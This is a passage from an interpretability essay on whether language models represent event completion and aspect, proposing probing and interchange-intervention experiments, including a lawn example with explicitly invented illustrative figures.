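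*Representation in large language models* (2025) has similar conditions for information and use but leaves out misrepresentation, arguing that calling a state a misrepresentation doesn't by itself explain a failure. It also objects that Harding's verdicts are less general because they hold only for a particular task. For aspect, this seems more like an advantage, because a model may use completion to answer questions about a shed without using it to choose verb forms. Misrepresentation is also worth testing for even if it isn't part of the definition, because a detector for "for an hour" makes different mistakes from a model that has misjudged how far the mowing got.

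### Can a model trained on text have event meaning?

Some researchers would say that no such test can find event meaning in a model trained only on text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known argument for this in 2020. They define meaning as a relation between linguistic forms and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to communicate, and the model's training data contains only the forms.

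Bender and Koller (2020) imagine an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands and learns to imitate their messages. It chats convincingly until one of them is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has never come across a bear or a stick and no earlier message covers the situation. A model might likewise learn that "there is a shed" tends to follow "she built a shed" without connecting either sentence to actual sheds.

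The main reply comes from conceptual role semantics, the view that a representation gets its content from its role in the system's reasoning. Harding cites Piantadosi and Hill (2022) and Pavlick (2023) as proposing it for language models. Aspect is a good case for this view. Suppose someone infers that there is a shed from "she built a shed" but not from "she was building a shed", and can say what would still have to happen in the second case for there to be a shed. It is hard to see what else they would need to understand the difference between the two verb forms.

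Harding points out that inferential roles alone may not connect a model to the world. Pavlick adds a causal theory of reference to make that connection, while Mollo and Millière (2023) suggest that later stages of training give models tasks that involve the world. Alternatively, representing something might be a matter of carrying information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that language models face no special barrier on this account. But even a model with random weights carries information, so the account needs a further condition, such as the model using that information.

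The dispute over reference matters less to whether a model represents an event's endpoint than to whether it represents a shed. If a novel says that a character built a shed, the sentence refers to no actual shed, but readers still distinguish it from one saying that she was building a shed. They understand how one description of an event bears on others, and tests of inference can measure that. Someone who accepts Bender and Koller's argument can read a positive result as showing how a model organises descriptions of events, and still deny that its word "shed" refers to anything. Harding similarly sets the dispute aside by defining representation relative to a task.

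### Tests that take away the usual cue

Researchers could test whether a direction learned from one cue also works for another. They could subtract the average hidden state for sentences with "for an hour" from the average for sentences with "in an hour", then check whether the resulting direction separates "ate an apple" from "ate apples". The hidden states should come from a word that follows all of these phrases, so that a left-to-right model has already processed them.

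Success could still come from surface cues, because markers of telicity occur together in ordinary text. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, models preferred "in" after "three daxes", so a direction learned from "in an hour" might also respond to numbers. The test set should therefore include pairs such as "played the sonata" and "played the piano", where the determiner is the same and the answer depends only on knowledge about sonatas and pianos.

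Other languages provide more pairs to compare. In *Zero-shot Cross-Linguistic Learning of Event Semantics*, Alikhani, Kober and colleagues (2022) collected image captions in six languages. German speakers described ongoing activities mostly in the plain present, as in *Zwei Männer spielen Wii* ("two men are playing on a Wii"), and only about 7% of the captions about atelic activities used a progressive. If a direction learned from English progressives tracks the view of the event rather than "-ing", it should also identify these plain-present captions as ongoing.

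Alikhani and colleagues also report that lexical aspect can be predicted in a language without any labelled examples from it. This is a kind of transfer, but translation usually preserves the verb, so a classifier that had memorised "build" as telic could apply the same label to the German *bauen*.

One test keeps the sentence with the cue the same and changes the event. "Ann mowed the lawn for an hour" could follow either "The lawn takes her forty minutes" or "The lawn takes her three hours". She has probably finished in the first case but not in the second. A reader would compare the two lengths of time, so a model that does the same isn't taking a shortcut. A model that had only learned to associate "three hours" with unfinished jobs would fail when Ann mows a three-hour lawn for four hours.

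The Russian captions hold grammatical aspect constant without anyone having to write new sentences. All of them are imperfective, mostly because they describe the present, where Russian has no perfective, but 22% are telic, 49% atelic and the rest stative. A telicity probe can't succeed on them by detecting grammatical aspect, though it could still use the verb. In Russian Wikipedia sentences, where half the verbs are perfective, telicity and grammatical aspect are highly correlated.

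A prompt could define a new verb, "blick". If blicking a fence means painting it from one end to the other, "Ann was blicking the fence when it started to rain" doesn't imply that Ann blicked the fence. If blicking a fence means putting some paint on it, the same sentence does imply that she blicked it. This tests the imperfective paradox with a verb for which the model has no stored label, and the object is the same in both versions. The small models that Ma and Miyao tested could have sorted verbs by whether they take an object, which would not work here.

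The definition can contain a cue, such as "from one end to the other", so researchers would need several wordings, including short stories that show someone blicking without defining the word. They should also test whether the model can describe what blicking involves. If it can't, its wrong answer about Ann may only mean that it failed to learn the word.

Researchers could collect questions that people agree on but a model gets wrong, and check what the hidden states indicate about the event. If the model has misrepresented an unfinished gazebo as finished, it should answer that the gazebo exists and that the carpenter needs no more wood, and it should accept "the gazebo he built" as a good continuation. Correcting the hidden state should then correct all three errors. The collection also needs questions about finished gazebos that the model treats as unfinished. Otherwise, any edit that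 made the model less likely to treat events as finished would appear to work.

The three hypotheses predict different results:

| Test | Surface cues | Idle structure | Used structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cue | The direction doesn't transfer | It transfers, but editing along it doesn't change conclusions | It transfers, and editing along it changes conclusions |
| Same cue, different event | Hidden states carry no usable difference in completion | They do, but answers don't depend on it | They do, and answers depend on it |
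| New verb | The model treats both definitions alike | Hidden states differ as the definitions require, but answers don't depend on this | Hidden states differ, and answers depend on the difference |
| Errors | Errors follow misleading cues | Correcting the hidden state has no effect | Correcting it corrects related conclusions together |

### Swapping part of a hidden state

In an *interchange intervention*, researchers run a model on two inputs, the *base* and the *source*. They copy part of a hidden state from the source run into the base run and let the base run continue. If the copied part stands for one fact, the output should change as if only that fact had changed.

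The method depends on finding the right part to copy. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show why with a tiny network that outputs "true" when both of its inputs, *p* and *q*, are 1. It computes two hidden numbers,

*h*₁ = 0.94*p* − 0.34*q* and *h*₂ = 0.34*p* + 0.94*q*,

and outputs "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. With *p* = 0 and *q* = 1, the numbers are −0.34 and 0.94, so the output is "false". With both inputs at 1, they are 0.60 and 1.28, and the output is "true".

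If *h*₁ stood for *p*, copying it from the second run into the first should give "true", since *p* would now be 1 and *q* already was. But the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still outputs "false". The network does represent *p* separately, but this test misses it because the representation is rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating the pair of numbers back gives *p* and *q*, and copying *p* from the second run into the first then produces "true".

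*Distributed alignment search* finds such rotations automatically:

1. Write down a simple algorithm that might explain the model's behaviour, with a variable such as "the job is finished".
2. Choose a layer, the tokens to edit and a number of dimensions *k*.
3. Rotate the base and source hidden states with an orthogonal matrix *R*, replace the first *k* coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotate back.
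4. Finish the base run and compare its output with what the algorithm would give if only its variable had come from the source.
5. Adjust *R* to reduce the mismatch, without changing the model's weights, and repeat over many pairs.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps that give the algorithm's output. A swap inserts values that the model computed for a real sentence, unlike the exaggerated push in the Russian study. But no single sentence may produce the resulting combination of base and source values. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) deals with this problem.

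A perfect score can still be misleading. Geiger and colleagues applied the method to a BERT model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one example, the two sentences were "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi". They looked for a variable recording whether the first word ("taxi") entails the second ("car"). In layer 9, swapping 256 of the 768 dimensions gave the predicted output every time.

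They then searched for a further rotation inside those 256 dimensions and found a part that recorded only which word was in the first sentence. Swapping it had the effect predicted for that word 98% of the time. What looked like a representation of entailment was two word identities stored side by side. When they tried the same thing on a small network that had learned to compare objects, the accuracy was only 51%, about chance. That network represented whether two objects were the same without storing the objects themselves in the same dimensions. (These scores come from the pairs used to find the rotations, so they may be a little high.)

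Likewise, an apparent variable for "the lawn is finished" could be just "mow" and "for an hour" stored side by side. Later layers might still combine the two into a fact about the lawn, as the BERT model must have combined its two words somewhere to judge the sentences correctly. Researchers would then need to look for the variable there.

### The lawn experiment

In *Scanning Machine Brains*, Chen describes the lack of reliable minimal pairs for aspect. Interchange interventions partly avoid this problem because the paired sentences can differ in more than completion, as long as researchers have enough pairs to separate completion from the other differences.

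Suppose they find a candidate subspace using sentences about sheds, letters and apples, and then fix it. They test it on four texts about a lawn, each followed by "Then she went inside":

- *Base*: Ann mowed the lawn.
- *Hour*: Ann mowed the lawn for an hour.
- *Tree*: Ann mowed the lawn as far as the apple tree.
- *Hour, done*: Ann mowed the lawn for an hour, and there was nothing left to cut.

They always run the model on the base text. In a middle layer, at the tokens of "Then she went inside", they replace the values in the candidate subspace with those from one of the other texts. These tokens are the same in all four texts, and they come after the mowing, so their hidden states can reflect everything about it.

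The researchers then ask the model, "Is the whole lawn mowed?" In a separate run, they give it "She told Ben that she had" and compare the probabilities of "mowed" and "been mowing" as the next words. This comparison shows whether the swap affects the choice of verb form.

Comparing "mowed the lawn" with "mowed the lawn for an hour" cannot by itself show whether a subspace represents the event or just the added phrase. A subspace that only recorded the presence of "for an hour" could also lower the probability of "yes" if the model had learned that the phrase goes with unfinished jobs. The other two texts separate these explanations, because the lawn is unfinished in *Tree* without the phrase and finished in *Hour, done* even though the phrase is present.

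**All the numbers in this table are invented.** The first figure in each cell is the probability of "yes" to the question about the lawn, and the second is the probability of "been mowing" when the only alternative is "mowed".

| Swapped values come from | Surface cues | Idle structure | Used structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | 0.92 / 0.10 | 0.92 / 0.10 | 0.92 / 0.10 |
| *Hour* | 0.50 / 0.40 | 0.92 / 0.10 | 0.48 / 0.36 |
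| *Tree* | 0.91 / 0.11 | 0.91 / 0.10 | 0.45 / 0.34 |
| *Hour, done* | 0.52 / 0.39 | 0.92 / 0.11 | 0.90 / 0.12 |

The surface-cue hypothesis predicts that the output changes whenever the source contains "for an hour", while the used-structure hypothesis predicts that it changes whenever the lawn is unfinished in the source. The idle-structure hypothesis predicts no change, even though a probe on the same subspace could distinguish finished lawns from unfinished ones.

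The probability of "been mowing" might also rise to 0.40 while the answer about the lawn stays at 0.92. The subspace would then control verb forms without affecting this conclusion about the event. The existing edits of Russian and English models are compatible with that result.

Even a perfect subspace would probably not change the answer completely, because the model can still draw directly on the words "Ann mowed the lawn" while answering, and these don't indicate that anything was left uncut.

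Several controls would make a positive result much more convincing:

- **Reverse the question.** A swap that lowers "yes" for "Is the whole lawn mowed?" should raise it for "Is any of the lawn still uncut?" A direction for disagreeing would lower both.
- **Ask about things that shouldn't change.** The model should still answer that Ann did some mowing, and that it was Ann who did it.
- **Use an activity.** After "Ann jogged" and "Ann jogged for an hour", a swap should leave the answer to "Did Ann jog?" unchanged.
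- **Swap between texts that agree.** Values from "Ann cut every blade of grass" should have no effect on the base text, despite the different wording.
- **Swap in the other direction.** Values from the base text should make the model more confident that the lawn in *Tree* is finished.
- **Swap random subspaces.** These should have the same number of dimensions and cause changes of about the same size.
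- **Search for components.** If the subspace splits into one part for the verb and another for the time phrase, it doesn't yet represent completion.
- **Ask people.** "Ann mowed the lawn for an hour" only suggests that she didn't finish, so human answers are a better standard than a textbook label.

The model must also respond differently to the four texts without any edit. If it answers "yes" to all four with the same confidence, the swaps can't be expected to change that answer, and the researchers would have to examine other conclusions.

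### Grammar shared across languages

The nearest precedent, *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025), examines whether models use the same internal features for a grammatical category in different languages. It covers Llama-3-8B, trained mostly on English text, and Aya-23-8B, designed for 23 languages.

They trained a sparse autoencoder on each model's middle layer to find these features. For each category and language, they also trained a linear probe and found the 32 features that most influenced its prediction. Up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

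Removing the shared features made the probes much worse. In Llama, probe performance fell to 61% when the researchers removed every feature that at least two languages shared. It fell to 64% when they removed only the most widely shared quarter of those features, so that quarter accounted for most of the drop.

Brinkmann and colleagues then changed one feature at a time while the models translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the tense, gender or number of the translation, and seldom changed the other grammatical categories. Some interventions failed or produced nonsense, and they had to tune the strength of the intervention for each category and language. Some features with a large effect on a probe had little effect on what the model wrote.

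These findings are evidence against the simplest surface-cue explanation. English and Russian mark aspect with different forms, such as "-ing" and *napisal*, so a feature that responded to the same category in both languages couldn't be detecting one particular ending. The translation experiment also shows that such features affect the model's output as well as probe results. It didn't test aspect, but models may well have shared features for aspect too.

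A shared feature for "imperfective" would still not capture event meaning, because it would respond the same way to "she was running" and "she was building a shed" in every language. Languages can also share surface cues. "Always" and its Russian equivalent, *vsegda*, both tend to go with repeated actions, so a model could learn one feature for both words and whatever usually accompanies them.

A better test would compare languages using sentences where grammatical aspect and event structure don't match. In the Russian for "he finished writing the letter", a feature for grammatical aspect should mark "writing" as imperfective, while a feature for the event should mark the letter as complete, as in English. Copying the event feature's value from the Russian sentence into the model's processing of an English text about an unfinished letter should then make the model more likely to output that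 the letter is ready to post.

Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, looked for features that are more active in texts with clearer characters, event sequences and settings. Removing these features from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B harmed story completion and performance on questions about narratives more than removing random features did. It did not cause comparable harm on elementary science questions.

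This suggests that some features contribute specifically to processing stories. But a story has a clear sequence of events whether or not an action in it, such as mowing a lawn, is completed, and the automatically generated descriptions of many features mention grammar and syntax. Liu and colleagues also removed the features in sets of hundreds or thousands, so the experiment can't show what any single feature represents.

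### What a successful swap could still miss

Interchange interventions are almost meaningless if researchers can transform the hidden states in any way they like. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, some transformation makes any neural network that solves a task appear to follow any algorithm for that task. One assumption is that every input produces a different hidden state. A sufficiently flexible transformation can then identify the input, carry out the algorithm itself instead of relying on the network to do so, and choose a hidden state that leads to the required output.

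Sutter and colleagues gave models from the Pythia family sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". Their hypothesised algorithm had a variable for the order of the names. With a flexible transformation, the swaps matched the algorithm perfectly even in models with random weights, which can't do the task.

One partial safeguard is to allow only rotations, as in the lawn experiment. Linear transformations came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose during training roughly as the model's performance did. But they sometimes scored higher than the model, so they too may learn part of the task.

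The other safeguard is to test on new material. When the training and test sentences had no names in common, even the flexible transformation did badly. For aspect, the test should therefore use new verbs, objects, time phrases and questions. If a subspace worked only for sentences about sheds and letters, we would learn little from it about how the model handles sentences about lawns.

Allowing only rotations assumes that the model encodes completion linearly. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a large pretrained language model as of August 2025. That makes the assumption reasonable, but researchers have mostly searched with linear methods, which would miss such a variable.

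Even a perfect score doesn't show that the hypothesised algorithm is the only one that fits. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) raises this problem for research on the inner workings of networks in general, and Sutter and colleagues cite it for the finding that many algorithms can match the same network. A variable for "the job is finished" might be hard to distinguish from one for "nobody needs to go back to it". Researchers have to think of cases that separate the two themselves, such as someone giving up on building a shed for good, where the job is unfinished but nobody needs to go back to it.

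A model may also not represent event structure as a single variable. It could use one set of dimensions for whether an event has an endpoint and another for whether the event reached it, or it could use different features for building, eating and travelling. Swapping only one of these would have a partial effect, or would affect only some verbs. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version of distributed alignment search that learns how many dimensions a variable needs. This method would help if the variable takes up more dimensions than expected, but not if it is spread over several layers.

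A failed swap is therefore hard to interpret. In the BERT model that judged pairs of sentences, swaps for entailment and negation together matched the algorithm at most 67% of the time in layer 7, but every time in layer 9. Anyone who had tried only layer 7 might have concluded that BERT didn't use those variables.

If swapping the candidate subspace doesn't change the answer, swapping the entire hidden state at the same tokens would help to explain why. Suppose a full swap from *Tree* lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.92 to 0.40, but a swap of only the candidate subspace lowers it to 0.91. The information that affects the answer is then present at those tokens, and the researchers have chosen the wrong subspace. If the full swap has no effect either, they have chosen the wrong tokens or the wrong layer, or the model gets that information directly from the sentence about the mowing.
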